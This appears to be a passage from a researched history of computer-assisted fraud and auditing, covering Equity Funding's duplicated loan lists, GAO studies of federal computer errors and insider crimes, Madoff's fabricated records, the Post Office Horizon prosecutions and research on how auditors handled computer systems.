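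The other important use of the computer was to print a list of loans. In the audit of the 1972 accounts, the auditors needed a list of individual loans that added up to the total in the ledger. The genuine loans added up to far less, so staff had the computer list them over and over until they reached the ledger total. The printout left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. By Robertson's account, about 20,000 programs appeared as 50,000. When Grosman's team took over in April 1973, it found loans of $43 million in the computer file and about $108 million in the ledger.

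The trick was designed so that an auditor who asked to see the file for any line on the list would get a genuine one, with a promissory note signed by a real borrower.

In a simplified, hypothetical case, a lender has 10,000 genuine loans and lists each one twice, so the list has 20,000 lines and double the true value. An auditor picks 50 lines at random, which form 1,225 pairs. Any given pair has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being two copies of the same loan, so the auditor has about a 6 percent chance of drawing both copies of at least one loan. The other 94 percent of the time, the auditor traces 50 lines to 50 genuine files and sees no sign that half of the list is false.

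A computer sort on the full loan numbers would put the two copies of each loan next to each other and find all 10,000 duplicates. The sort would not work without the first two digits, because the remaining three allow only 1,000 different endings. Even a list of 10,000 genuine loans would have about ten loans for each ending, so a repeated ending would not indicate a duplicate.

Robertson reports that the real auditors drew a much larger sample, selecting 2,000 loans to confirm directly with borrowers. If the computer had spread the duplicates evenly over the list, a random sample of that size would have contained about 64 pairs, so the conspirators could not rely on chance to keep them out. One conspirator ran the sample back through the computer to find the duplicates, and the company then supplied other names and addresses for them. Some confirmation requests went to employees or their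 friends, who knew what to reply. If the auditors asked for the file on a loan they had already seen, staff brought the papers for a different loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged some. A larger sample would not have solved the problem while the company controlled both the list and the addresses.

Many of the people who did this work were outside the computer department but still had access to the machines, programs and files. This was a failure of general controls, like the one that let Davis's bank programmer hide his overdraft. A manager at the bank could have enforced the separation of duties, but at Equity Funding the senior managers were running the fraud.

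### Papers made to order

Staff apparently prepared documents for the false entries only when an auditor asked for them. If an auditor picked an invented policy, they forged an application, a medical report and a copy of the policy, or used the papers from a genuine policy that had ended. Late in the fraud, the company set up a small office a couple of miles from headquarters, where young women produced these files in bulk, seemingly without understanding what they were for. The office was far behind in this work when the company collapsed.

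The false bonds required more planning. The company told its auditors that a Chicago bank was holding them, and rented an office there under a name close to the bank's. For some time, the conspirators mailed letters to the office addressed to the bank, so that postal workers would get used to delivering them. When the auditors wrote to confirm the bonds, an officer of the company traveled to Chicago to receive the request. It did not come for several days, and the conspirators feared that the real bank had it, but the auditors had forgotten to mail it. The request eventually arrived, and the officer apparently signed it and sent it back.

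One outside accounting firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, came close to discovering the fraud. A reinsurer's parent company had sent the firm's accountants to check that the policyholders existed. Robertson reports that early in 1971 they found problems, including missing files, with more than 20 percent of the policies they sampled. The obvious next step was to write to the policyholders, but Equity Funding's managers never let auditors do this, saying that it would upset the salesmen. The accountants instead sent about 66 letters to the salesmen, and 49 came back confirming the policies. On the accountants' next visit, Equity Funding said it was too busy to help, and they left and did not return.

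A dismissed employee, Ronald Secrist, exposed the fraud. He had worked for two of the company's insurers, and on March 7, 1973, he told New York's insurance department and the stock analyst Raymond Dirks what he knew. Other former employees then came forward. Later that month, the company's auditors finally telephoned people from some suspicious batches of policies. Of the 35 they reached, six said they had the policies in question.

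Government officials had done no better than the auditors. Ray Garrett, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told a Senate subcommittee that his staff had looked into reports of overstated assets in 1971 (*Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*, 1973). They questioned three former employees, who said that nothing was wrong. One of them, John Templeton, later testified at the auditors' trial about income he had been unable to support when he was the company's controller in 1968.

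### "Computer fraud" or "computer-assisted fraud"

The case quickly became a standard example of computer crime. *Criminals con the computer*, a newspaper article from October 1974, described an overdraft fraud much like the one Davis reported and called the $1,300 involved trivial compared with the millions lost at Equity Funding. The AICPA (1984) itself later listed Equity Funding among headline-making frauds involving electronic data processing. Kalat's *Nervous System*, subtitled "The Computer Crime of the Century", explains that auditors in 1973 did not expect to have to audit a company's software as well as its bookkeeping.

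Flory and Cooper give the most technical version. They write that secret code numbers linked the false policies, and that special programs used these codes to leave those policies out of selected printouts, which helped deceive auditors. They are partly right. Grosman found that department numbers or billing codes marked the false policies, and investigators used the codes to separate them from the real ones. But he calls the case "an ordinary securities fraud" and says it involved no special technology or unusual programming. Neither he nor the committee mentions a program built to hide policies from auditors.

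The AICPA committee reached a similar view. It preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud", because the computer was important for concealment but not essential to the basic fraudulent acts. It concluded that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and that auditors could have applied them by hand. Since it found no new or unique use of computers, it recommended no new standards or procedures for computerized records. It suggested only minor changes elsewhere, such as clarifying when auditors of life insurers should write to policyholders.

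The committee was less satisfied with what the profession had told the public about fraud. The auditing standard at the time warned that an ordinary audit "cannot be relied upon" to disclose it. The committee agreed that no audit could guarantee that a company was free of fraud, even large-scale fraud, because skillful forgery and collusion can defeat any test. But it thought auditors were obliged to discover any material fraud that customary procedures would reveal, and it asked the AICPA to consider rewriting the passage.

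Few accounting firms seem to have changed how they audited computerized accounts because of the scandal, at least at first. Flory and Cooper asked 500 firms and practitioners about this in November 1973, about eight months after the fraud became public. Of the 105 that gave usable answers, 42 percent reported only informal discussion among their staff, 23 percent were waiting for the lawsuits to end, and 3 percent had made formal changes. The survey had so few replies and came so early that it is weak evidence of what firms did later.

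### Whether the committee was right

The committee had an interest in the answer, because the AICPA's president had appointed it and the AICPA wrote the standards it found adequate. The committee also deliberately avoided finding out what Equity Funding's auditors had done, because assessing fault was not part of its job. Its claim that proper procedures would have worked was therefore a professional judgment about a hypothetical audit, based on the trustee's reports, interviews and some of the company's records.

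Two of its five members, J. T. Arenberg and Robert Holsen, dissented from publishing the report while major lawsuits were under way. They argued that new evidence might change the conclusions and that the committee had not discussed the report with the auditors involved. They were also concerned that if the standards needed no changes, readers might conclude that the audits had been deficient. In their dissent, they objected to the timing and did not dispute the finding that the standards were adequate.

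The committee dated its report February 1975, but the public did not see it until June. In between, on May 20, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted three of Equity Funding's auditors of securities fraud and of making false statements in official filings. Julian Weiner was the partner in charge of the audits. Marvin Lichtig had supervised the work until 1968, when he became an officer of the company, and Solomon Block took over from him.

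In *United States v. Weiner* (1978), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and described the audits in detail. The company told Weiner and Lichtig that $13.5 million of the supposed customer loans for 1968 was really commissions from brokers. They left it recorded as loans and did not ask for confirmation. Templeton found that 7 of about 390 programs had ended but recorded this as 18 percent instead of 1.8 percent, which raised an estimate in the same accounts from $667,000 to $6.67 million. The auditors' papers had the right figure on another sheet and a note by the wrong one that read "To be revised", but nobody revised it.

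The court's account of the loan list is the best evidence for the committee's view. For 1969, staff added $2 million to the printed total without adding any loans to the list. For 1970 they did it again with $10 million. This time Frank West, an accountant on the audit team, added up a few sample pages, multiplied by the number of pages, and found that the loans fell far short of the total. He found the false figure by simple arithmetic, without access to the program. Samuel Lowell, an Equity Funding executive, testified that he offered Block a trip to Rome in return for his cooperation. The company then gave Block a made-up explanation of the gap, and he asked no more questions.

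In later years the list did add up, because staff had filled it with repeated loans. They may well have switched to this more elaborate method because West had detected the cruder one.

Other warnings required no knowledge of computers. Many large entries had no supporting documents, so asking for them would have revealed that something was wrong. According to Robertson, Equity Funding claimed to have sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, most of it for Pennsylvania Life, whose own prospectus credited Equity Funding with only $58.6 million. No auditor or regulator seems to have noticed this public discrepancy until a newspaper pointed it out in April 1973.

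The committee was probably right about the loans. But the convictions make the case a poor test of customary procedures. The trial judge thought that the three men "were the victims of the fraud for some period of time", and that at some point they must have realized what was happening and gone along with it. Better procedures would have been of little use to auditors who were willing to ignore the results.

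The committee's case is weaker on the false policies, which are a better test because other firms examined them. Haskins & Sells, which had its own guide to electronic systems, audited the life insurer from 1968 to 1971. It took the premiums that the parent company credited to the insurer as evidence that the policyholders existed. But a lump-sum payment between two related companies could not show that any particular customer had paid. To check that, an auditor needed the loan records of the marketing subsidiary, which a different firm audited. Peat, Marwick had a narrower assignment and found real problems, but it let the company talk it out of going further.

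The most direct check was to ask the policyholders, and the committee admitted that auditors had not considered this particularly useful. They saw little reason for a life insurer to invent policies, since each policy is a promise to pay and so adds to the insurer's liabilities. But reinsurance removed the liability and brought in cash. The committee still maintained that customary tests would have found the false policies if the auditor had worked with both companies' records. It conceded that the same tests might have failed on several other assets, such as the debts owed by the two shell companies, because Equity Funding secretly controlled the people who would have confirmed them.

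The committee also understated how useful a computer would have been to an honest auditor. Its first step for detecting the false loans was to prepare a list, under the auditor's control, with names and full account numbers. It said that an auditor could do this by hand, but with about 20,000 loans, using a computer was more practical. The committee wrote that an auditor who relied on the client's programs would need "adequate technical training and proficiency in EDP techniques" to check them. West's arithmetic had been enough to find a false total, but once the list added up, the easiest way to find the repeated loans was to sort them.

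The committee's weakest step was generalizing from this fraud to standards as a whole. Catching the fraud did not require a new rule on computers, because auditors could have found the false loans by insisting on complete lists and asking for documents. But the case is weak evidence about what auditors needed at honest companies whose systems had already stopped printing the detail that such checks depend on. The AICPA had in any case issued SAS 3 shortly before the committee finished its report. SAS 3 would probably not have saved Equity Funding's investors, because the auditors there had not checked internal controls, although existing standards already required them to study those controls.

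## Other failures: computer errors, fabricated records and the Post Office Horizon case

At Equity Funding, senior managers used a computer to support their own fraud. Other failures had more ordinary causes. Programs made mistakes that nobody checked, or employees stole because nobody enforced basic controls. Some of these cases called for auditors who understood computers, but in others it would have been enough for auditors, managers or prosecutors to follow existing rules.

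### Errors that nobody checked

By the mid-1970s, US federal computers were issuing more than 1.7 billion payments, bills, orders and other actions a year that no person reviewed, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed In Managing Automated Decisionmaking By Computers Throughout The Federal Government* (1976). They included $26 billion in payments, not counting payroll, and $10 billion in bills. These totals are minimums, because GAO surveyed only 15 agencies and some of them listed only representative examples of their computer applications. The agencies described 128 applications, and in 35 of them nobody looked at any of the output before it took effect.

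One computer program paid more than 185,000 veterans in on-the-job training. The monthly payment was supposed to fall every six months, on the assumption that the veteran's wages would rise. On one type of form, the program applied the falling rates only if a clerk had entered code 77. If the clerk left it out, the program kept paying the highest rate, because the designer had forgotten to make it reject incomplete forms. The Veterans Administration's internal auditors tested 121 of these forms and found the code missing from 22. The problem led to potential overpayments of $700,000.

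The auditors found this by looking at source documents, as they might have done in a paper system. An auditor using test data would have found the gap before any veteran was overpaid, by submitting one form without the code to see whether the program accepted it.

A Navy program that scheduled aircraft parts for overhaul had errors of a different kind. It counted some requirements twice. It also failed to reduce recorded demand when customers canceled orders, because its designer had believed cancellations would be rare. The Naval Audit Service estimated that the errors caused millions of dollars of unnecessary or premature overhauls. Navy officials disputed the figure but acknowledged the errors. An auditor who compared inputs with outputs could easily have missed them, because the program treated every part consistently. To find them, someone had to examine whether the program's logic made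 sense.

Some errors were potentially dangerous. An Army computer was supposed to refer every order for radioactive items to a manager, but 29 of the 86 items auditors checked had the wrong code. In one year the computer filled at least 38 orders for such items automatically. A later study found that the recipients could use them safely.

Better computer auditing could catch these errors, as it had in the cases GAO described, which came from the agencies' own internal audit reports. But auditors seldom looked. Some internal audit groups rarely examined a program's logic because they lacked the expertise. None of the nine groups GAO asked had a list of its agency's automated applications, and a given function might be audited only every two to eight years. GAO (1977) again called for federal internal auditors to do much more work on computer systems.

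The total cost is uncertain. GAO found 32 relevant audit reports from seven agencies over 23 months. Only 13 of them estimated a cost, and those estimates came to tens of millions of dollars a year. These estimates are small compared with the more than $40 billion a year that the unreviewed actions involved, according to GAO's *Automated Decisionmaking and Computer-Related Crimes* (1977), but they leave out programs that nobody had audited. GAO wrote in 1976 that there was no basis for estimating the total.

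### Insiders and weak controls

Also in April 1976, GAO published a companion study of deliberate misuse, *Computer-Related Crimes In Federal Programs*. It collected 69 cases from investigators' files and memories. At least 50 of the offenders were users of the system, such as claims clerks, rather than programmers or operators. In 43 cases, someone had entered false records into the computer. One supervisory clerk put through more than $90,000 in welfare claims for accomplices before an anonymous caller reported her.

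GAO put the losses at $2.16 million, but its list of cases shows that about $936,000 of that was potential loss in five cases where the crimes were discovered before they were complete. That leaves about $1.2 million, plus any losses in several cases that had no estimate. The average of $44,000 per case was about a tenth of the average in a collection of private-sector cases at the Stanford Research Institute. GAO could not say whether government systems had prevented larger crimes or larger crimes had gone undetected.

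GAO's staff examined 12 of the cases in detail and traced every one to weak controls. Seven involved a person with too many duties, and seven involved a suitable control or procedure that employees did not enforce. For example, one installation barred programmers from running the computer without approval, but the operators let them in anyway and even started the machine for them. One programmer used the time to develop software he hoped to sell.

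In nine of the 12 cases, auditors had not reviewed the system's controls before the crime. In two others, they had reported weaknesses, but agency managers did too little to fix them and the offenders took advantage.

Banks suffered larger losses. Roswell Steffen, the chief teller at a branch of the Union Dime Savings Bank in New York, stole about $1.5 million over roughly three years, until 1973. He took cash and used his computer terminal to enter false corrections to customers' accounts. When interest was due on an account or a customer complained, he covered the gap by transferring money in the records from another account. The bank learned of the theft only after police raided a bookmaker and found that Steffen, who earned about $11,000 a year, was betting as much as $30,000 a day.

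The ordinary remedy was to stop anyone who handled cash from correcting the accounts. But a computer would also have helped an auditor here, because Steffen had to make a great many corrections, and a list of them sorted by employee might have made him stand out.

The fraud at Wells Fargo is a stronger argument for computer auditing. The California bank announced a loss of about $21 million in early 1981. Ben Lewis, an operations officer, had exploited the system that settled transactions between branches. Each transaction had two halves, a credit and a debit, and the computer flagged any half that stayed unmatched for more than a few days. Lewis entered one half to release money, and before the deadline he matched it with a false entry, which then needed a match of its own. He did this for more than two years, until he made a mistake on a form.

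The bank's control checked only whether each entry had a match, and all of Lewis's entries did. An auditor who checked a single pair might have found nothing odd. Following the chain of matches would have shown that no real payment ever ended it, but tracing it through thousands of daily entries called for a computer.

### Madoff's printed trades

Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York used computers to fabricate evidence on a far larger scale than Equity Funding had. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it imaginary profit. Clients had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had put in.

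Madoff's staff looked up past share prices, chose trades that would have produced the returns he wanted, and entered them retroactively. Two programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote software that turned these trades into client statements and supporting records. Some programs varied the times and sizes of invented orders to make them look natural. Others faked reports from the Depository Trust Company, the central organization that holds most US shares. A federal jury convicted both men and three other employees in March 2014.

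Frank DiPascali, who ran much of the operation, testified that an accountant from KPMG once asked to see trading records that did not yet exist. Staff printed them, cooled the warm paper in a refrigerator and threw the bundle around to make it look used. Even an auditor who understands computers well has little protection against this if they rely on whatever the client prints.

The firm's own auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, a practice in a New York suburb with one active accountant, David Friehling. In November 2009 he pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that he had not carried out proper audits. He also had money invested with Madoff, so he was not independent. For years his practice had told the AICPA that it did no audits, which exempted it from review by other accountants.

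Asking the Depository Trust Company what shares it held for Madoff was the most useful test, and an old one. Madoff gave investigators his account number there in 2006 and expected them to catch him, but nobody checked. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2009 that the agency's staff had repeatedly failed to verify the trading with an independent party. Equity Funding had intercepted a confirmation request by renting an office under a false name. That would have been much harder with the country's central depository, so ordinary procedures would very probably have been enough to expose Madoff.

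### Shortfalls at the Post Office

In Britain, computer records made innocent people look guilty rather than hiding a crime. The Post Office, a state-owned company, runs most of its branches through self-employed operators called subpostmasters. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and operated. Staff entered each sale, payment and delivery of cash at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

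A fault found in 2015, involving a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland, shows how a shortfall could arise. A screen froze while an operator was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 delivered, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short, although nobody had taken anything. Comparing the cash sent with the cash received would have revealed the error, but an operator who saw only one end of the transfer could not easily do that.

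Operators who could not explain or repay a shortfall sometimes signed accounts stating that the cash was there, so they could open the next day. They could then be charged with false accounting. The Post Office sent its own auditors to count a branch's cash and compare it with Horizon's figure. This is a good test for missing cash if Horizon's figure is right, but it cannot check the figure itself.

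More than 900 operators faced prosecution between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *EY investigated by watchdog over audit of Post Office's Horizon system*. The Post Office brought most of the cases as private prosecutions, so the organization claiming the money also investigated the loss and decided what evidence to hand over.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997.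 Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

A defendant can rebut the presumption by pointing to evidence that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. This rule may be reasonable for a simple device whose faults are obvious. But Horizon linked thousands of branches, and its faults could appear at one counter and not at the next.

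Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the operators were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants. Fujitsu kept the error logs. Defendants needed these logs to raise doubts about the system, but had trouble getting them without raising doubts first. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, after being convicted of stealing about £74,000 that Horizon showed as missing. Her lawyers had challenged the system and asked for more data. Shortly before her trial, Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault that affected about 60 branches, but nobody told the defense.

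Restoring section 69 would probably not have been enough to prevent the convictions, because requiring proof that a computer is reliable does little if the court accepts a routine assurance as proof. Before Horizon, some branches used a floppy-disk program called Capture. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Lord Beamish described its faults and said that fewer than 30 cases based on it were in question. Because Capture came before Horizon, most of those prosecutions presumably took place while section 69 was still in force.

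### What the auditor reported and the judge found

Ernst & Young, now EY, was the Post Office's external auditor from the late 1980s until 2019, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC probes EY's Post Office audits following Horizon scandal*. In a letter to management after the audit for the year to March 2011, the firm criticized the general controls over the computer systems Fujitsu ran. Too many people had privileged access, which could allow unauthorized or erroneous transactions, and the firm couldn't always find evidence that the Post Office had approved or tested software changes before Fujitsu installed them.

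These were the right questions, but the purpose of the audit was to decide whether the accounts of the whole company were materially wrong. Suppose the auditor regarded errors below £5 million as immaterial. Two hundred false shortfalls of £24,000 would total £4.8 million, still below that threshold, though one was enough to ruin an operator. An unqualified opinion on the Post Office's accounts was therefore weak evidence about any particular branch's balance, and the 2011 letter was a reason to investigate further before relying on Horizon in court.

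In 2019, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 operators. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that the next version was better but still had significant defects. He found that bugs in both versions had created false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change branch transactions remotely without the operator knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. EY had warned about this type of access eight years earlier, though it had not reported that anyone had used it to create shortfalls.

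The Post Office settled with the operators for £57.7 million, and the government later pledged about £1.8 billion for compensation, according to City AM's *Watchdog launches probe into EY over Post Office audits following Horizon scandal*. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose evidence. Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in May 2024.

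Better computer auditing might well have exposed the faults years earlier. An auditor with access to Fujitsu's error logs could have checked which branches each bug had affected and compared them with the list of prosecutions. But Fujitsu's staff already knew about many of the bugs, so lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. Investigators could have looked for the transaction behind a shortfall before accusing anyone, and the law already required prosecutors to disclose evidence that helped the defense.

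### Where the Post Office case stands in late 2026

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams has completed its hearings and in July 2025 published a first volume on compensation and the scandal's human impact. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated on October 13, 2026, tracks the inquiry's recommendations. A separate police investigation is focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines gathered by NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* on December 1.

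The inquiry deliberately left the external auditors out of its scope. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, opened an investigation in 2025. It will examine whether Ernst & Young's audits for the four financial years ending in March 2015 to March 2018 met the standards of the time, particularly on matters related to Horizon (Financial Reporting Council, *Investigation regarding the audits of Post Office Limited by Ernst & Young*, 2025). Those years come after most of the prosecutions and after the 2011 letter. The regulator does not appear to have announced an outcome.

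Reform of the presumption has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It proposed to cover material generated by software, including AI, and to exclude breath-test readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could delay cases. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports that it also warned that new evidence rules would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose evidence. That is a fair point about the Post Office, although a stricter rule might have given defendants a better reason to demand the logs.

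On March 10, 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This partly addresses the ministry's concern, because prosecutors would not have to prove the reliability of evidence that nobody disputed. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, also thought the presumption had to be removed. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could contest computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it.

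Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, got the impression that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to continue. In September 2026, the ministry's page for the call for evidence still showed no response, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

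### The cases nobody sees

Case reports are a poor guide to how often audits fail, because they omit both the frauds that nobody discovered and those that a good audit prevented. GAO's 69 crimes were only those that investigators had found and could recall or locate in files that did not separate out computer crime. For one military inventory system, investigators thought that only a fifth of losses were reported. GAO later cited an estimate that 85 percent of computer crimes went unreported, but the figure is little more than a guess because nobody can count unreported crimes directly.

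Audits or special reviews uncovered 13 of GAO's 69 cases, or 19 percent. This percentage can understate the effect of audits because it leaves out any crimes they prevented. Suppose 100 employees are tempted to steal, and a review of controls removes the opportunity for 80 of them before they try. The other 20 steal, and auditors catch four of them while 16 come to light in other ways. Auditors would then be credited with a fifth of the recorded crimes, although their work prevented or caught 84 of the 100 potential thefts.

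Auditors had not reviewed the controls in nine of the 12 systems that GAO studied closely. This does not establish that the missing reviews allowed the crimes, because GAO did not study a comparison group of systems without crimes. If auditors had also skipped three-quarters of the systems where no crime occurred, the reviews would have made no visible difference.

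## How auditors coped: surveys, experiments and statistical studies

Researchers have studied how auditors handled computers on ordinary engagements by surveying auditors, asking groups of them to plan an audit of the same imaginary client, and reviewing the files of finished audits. Auditors seem to have been fairly good at sensing that a computer system was risky, but much worse at deciding what to test as a result.

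### Surveys from the 1970s

Auditors had little to read about computers between 1954 and 1977, and individual accountants struggled to find out about emerging problems, according to *A 25-year retrospective on the IIA's SAC projects* (Singleton and Flesher, 2003). *Systems, Auditability and Control* (SAC), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors in April 1977, was the first large attempt to document what auditors were doing.

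According to EDP Analyzer, the study began because members of two of the institute's committees believed that internal auditors were not coping with computers, and they wanted an objective check. IBM paid $500,000 for it, and the Stanford Research Institute did the work. Both sponsors had a stake in the results, since the auditors' institute stood to gain from a finding that companies should invest more in internal auditing, and IBM sold computers. IBM also had a seat on the four-person steering committee, though it asked the researchers to include users of every major brand of computer.

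After a preliminary mailing, the researchers concentrated on organizations that spent at least $22,000 a month renting computer equipment, because they expected to find more meaningful practices there. They sampled 500 such organizations in the United States and sent each chief executive three questionnaires, one each for top management, the head of data processing and the chief auditor. Of the 500 organizations, 283 (57 percent) responded.

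A response rate like this leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 40 percent of the organizations that replied, or 113, said their auditors tested computer programs. The true figure for the sample would be 23 percent if none of the 217 organizations that did not reply tested programs, and 66 percent if all of them did. The researchers telephoned 100 of the organizations that had not replied and asked them selected questions, to see whether they differed systematically from the others. They also visited 45 organizations in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. They picked these from a list of more than 300 that their advisers had suggested, so the visits are better evidence of good practice than of typical practice.

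The researchers found 28 audit techniques in use. The most common included software packages for examining a client's files, test data of the kind Davis had described in 1968, and "tagged" transactions, which auditors mark so they can follow them through the system. Companies were therefore using the textbook methods. But computer auditing was still a specialty within internal auditing at essentially all the organizations the researchers contacted, even though most of these organizations kept their financial records on computers. Participants also thought that most of the available tools were inadequate even for systems that processed transactions in batches, the simplest kind. EDP Analyzer wrote in its summary that internal auditors too often audited around the computer.

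The researchers compared four working systems with their catalog of more than 200 controls and found apparent gaps. In each case, the managers replied that the missing controls would cost more than they were worth. This may have been right, but it was only an opinion, because essentially none of the organizations in the study had thoroughly compared the costs of its controls with the benefits.

Computer professionals largely agreed on what auditors should do. When GAO asked 600 members of computing societies how to prevent errors like those in the Navy and veterans' systems, 263 replied. They recommended that auditors or other independent people review a system before it went into use and again soon afterward. Together, the two surveys suggest that by 1977 a lack of advice was no longer the main obstacle.

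The experts still had gaps in their knowledge. The National Bureau of Standards' *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security* contains the reports of ten working groups from a workshop of leading auditors and computer specialists, held in Miami Beach in March 1977. The reports record the consensus of invited experts, so they can't show how common any practice was. One group listed what an auditor of computer security needed to know, in eight categories ranging from software to risk analysis. It decided that complex systems required knowledge of so many disciplines that a mixed team should probably audit them.

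Another group proposed that auditors score each control from 1 to 10 for how well it protected access, accuracy and availability. The group admitted that there was no standard method for choosing the score, so if one auditor gave a password system a 4 and another gave it an 8, they had no agreed way to settle the difference. This problem was harder to fix than a shortage of training, because even a well-trained auditor could not say how much a control reduced the risk.

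The workshop also seems to have influenced GAO's 1979 standards. Its group on internal audit standards asked GAO to consider supplementary standards on system development, application controls and general controls, the same three subjects that the 1979 standards covered. The advice came partly from GAO itself, since GAO supported the workshop and a GAO audit manager had organized it.

### A practice lag of about a decade

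No one surveyed outside auditors year by year on whether they were doing what SAS 3 had required since the end of 1974. The practice lag therefore has to be estimated from indirect evidence, mostly about whether firms and companies had people who could do the work.

The 1977 study gives a minimum of about two and a half years. It covered internal auditors at large organizations, which could afford specialists more easily than most, but even there computer auditing had not become part of ordinary auditing. *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* (1982) reported that experienced computer auditors were scarce and that few educational institutions taught the subject extensively. It added that even well-intentioned organizations had tried to set up suitable controls but had been unable to keep up with computerization.

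The large accounting firms were short of specialists for longer. *An Examination of Auditor Planning Judgments in a Complex Accounting Information System* (Brazel and Agoglia, 2007) cites an estimate that each of the four largest firms employed about 100 computer specialists in 1990 and 5,000 in 2005. Suppose a firm in 1990 had 3,000 audit clients with significant computer systems, and each specialist could spend 1,500 hours a year on audits. The firm would then have had 50 specialist hours a year for each client, enough to interview the computer staff and test a few controls. With 5,000 specialists and the same number of clients, it would have had 2,500 hours for each, far more than a typical audit could use. Many of the specialists were probably doing other work, so audit testing probably grew less than their numbers did.

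The practice lag after SAS 3 was therefore probably between eight and fifteen years. It was about eight if most auditors were catching up soon after the 1982 guide appeared, and about fifteen if they needed until about 1990, when SAS 55 required them to understand internal control in every audit. SAS 3 had itself taken ten years to write, so most auditors did not meet even its modest demands until about 18 to 25 years after computers began to spread quickly.

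This estimate could be too high, because SAS 3 did not require a specialist on every audit. An ordinary auditor with a good checklist could review the controls in a simple payroll system. The estimate could also be too low, because a firm may employ specialists but rarely send them to clients.

The lag was probably much shorter for later standards, at least in the large firms. One office of a large firm was already applying the ideas in SAS 94 between 1996 and 1999, two to five years before the AICPA issued it.

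### Experiments with imaginary clients

It is hard to tell from a survey whether an auditor was weak or the client was difficult. In an experiment, every auditor gets the same client, so differences in their answers must come from the auditors or from something the researchers changed on purpose.

SAS 48 directed auditors to consider whether they needed a computer specialist, which assumes that specialists judge computerized systems better than other auditors do. *Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists*, a study from Virginia Tech, tested this assumption on a simple computerized system. It compared the two kinds of auditor on consensus (whether auditors agreed with one another), reliability (whether an auditor judged consistently) and self-insight (whether auditors knew which facts had influenced them).

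Both groups did well on all three measures, but experienced non-specialists agreed with one another less than the specialists did, and inexperienced non-specialists were less consistent. Only the experienced non-specialists gave much importance to separation of duties. That counts in their favor, because a lack of separation had allowed the overdraft fraud that Davis reported and contributed to many of the thefts in GAO's files.

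The study supports the claim that specialists judged more uniformly, but it doesn't show whether they were right more often. Specialists can agree because they all overlooked the same fault in a program.

The best-known experiment on auditors' confidence is unusable. *Are Financial Auditors Overconfident in Their Ability to Assess Risks* (Hunton, Wright and Wright, 2004) compared how financial auditors and computer specialists judged the risks of enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems. These are large software packages that run many of a company's functions, such as sales, purchasing and accounting, from shared data. The paper reported that financial auditors underestimated the added risks and were too confident in their ability to assess them without help.

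In 2014 Bentley University found that James Hunton, a former professor there, had committed research misconduct. Its ethics officer concluded that all the research he had done there "must now be considered suspect", according to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers. The next year, the American Accounting Association, which publishes the journal where the ERP study appeared, retracted 25 papers and a section of another, as Retraction Watch reported in *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). The association explained in *Retraction of articles related to James E. Hunton* that his coauthors could not supply the data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. It found no evidence that they had known what he was doing.

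The university's warning applies to all his research there, including papers that journals have not retracted. The claim about overconfident auditors may still be true, but it needs support from researchers who can produce their data. The association published these papers for years without anyone confirming that the data existed, which also shows how little accounting research was checked.

Brazel and Agoglia cited Hunton's paper to explain why they expected certain results, but they collected their own data, so their results don't depend on it. They recruited 74 audit seniors, who run the daily work of an audit, from six accounting firms. The seniors had an average of 3.7 years of experience and spent about half an hour on the case.

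The imaginary client had switched its sales and customer accounts to an ERP system in the middle of the year. Such a switch is risky because the company has to move its old data into the new system and connect additional control software to it. The seniors received the previous year's audit plan, which put control risk at 40 percent and listed 12 substantive procedures, budgeted at 93 hours in all. They also received a report in which a computer specialist on the audit team wrote that the system's controls appeared reliable. The seniors then assessed control risk and planned this year's testing.

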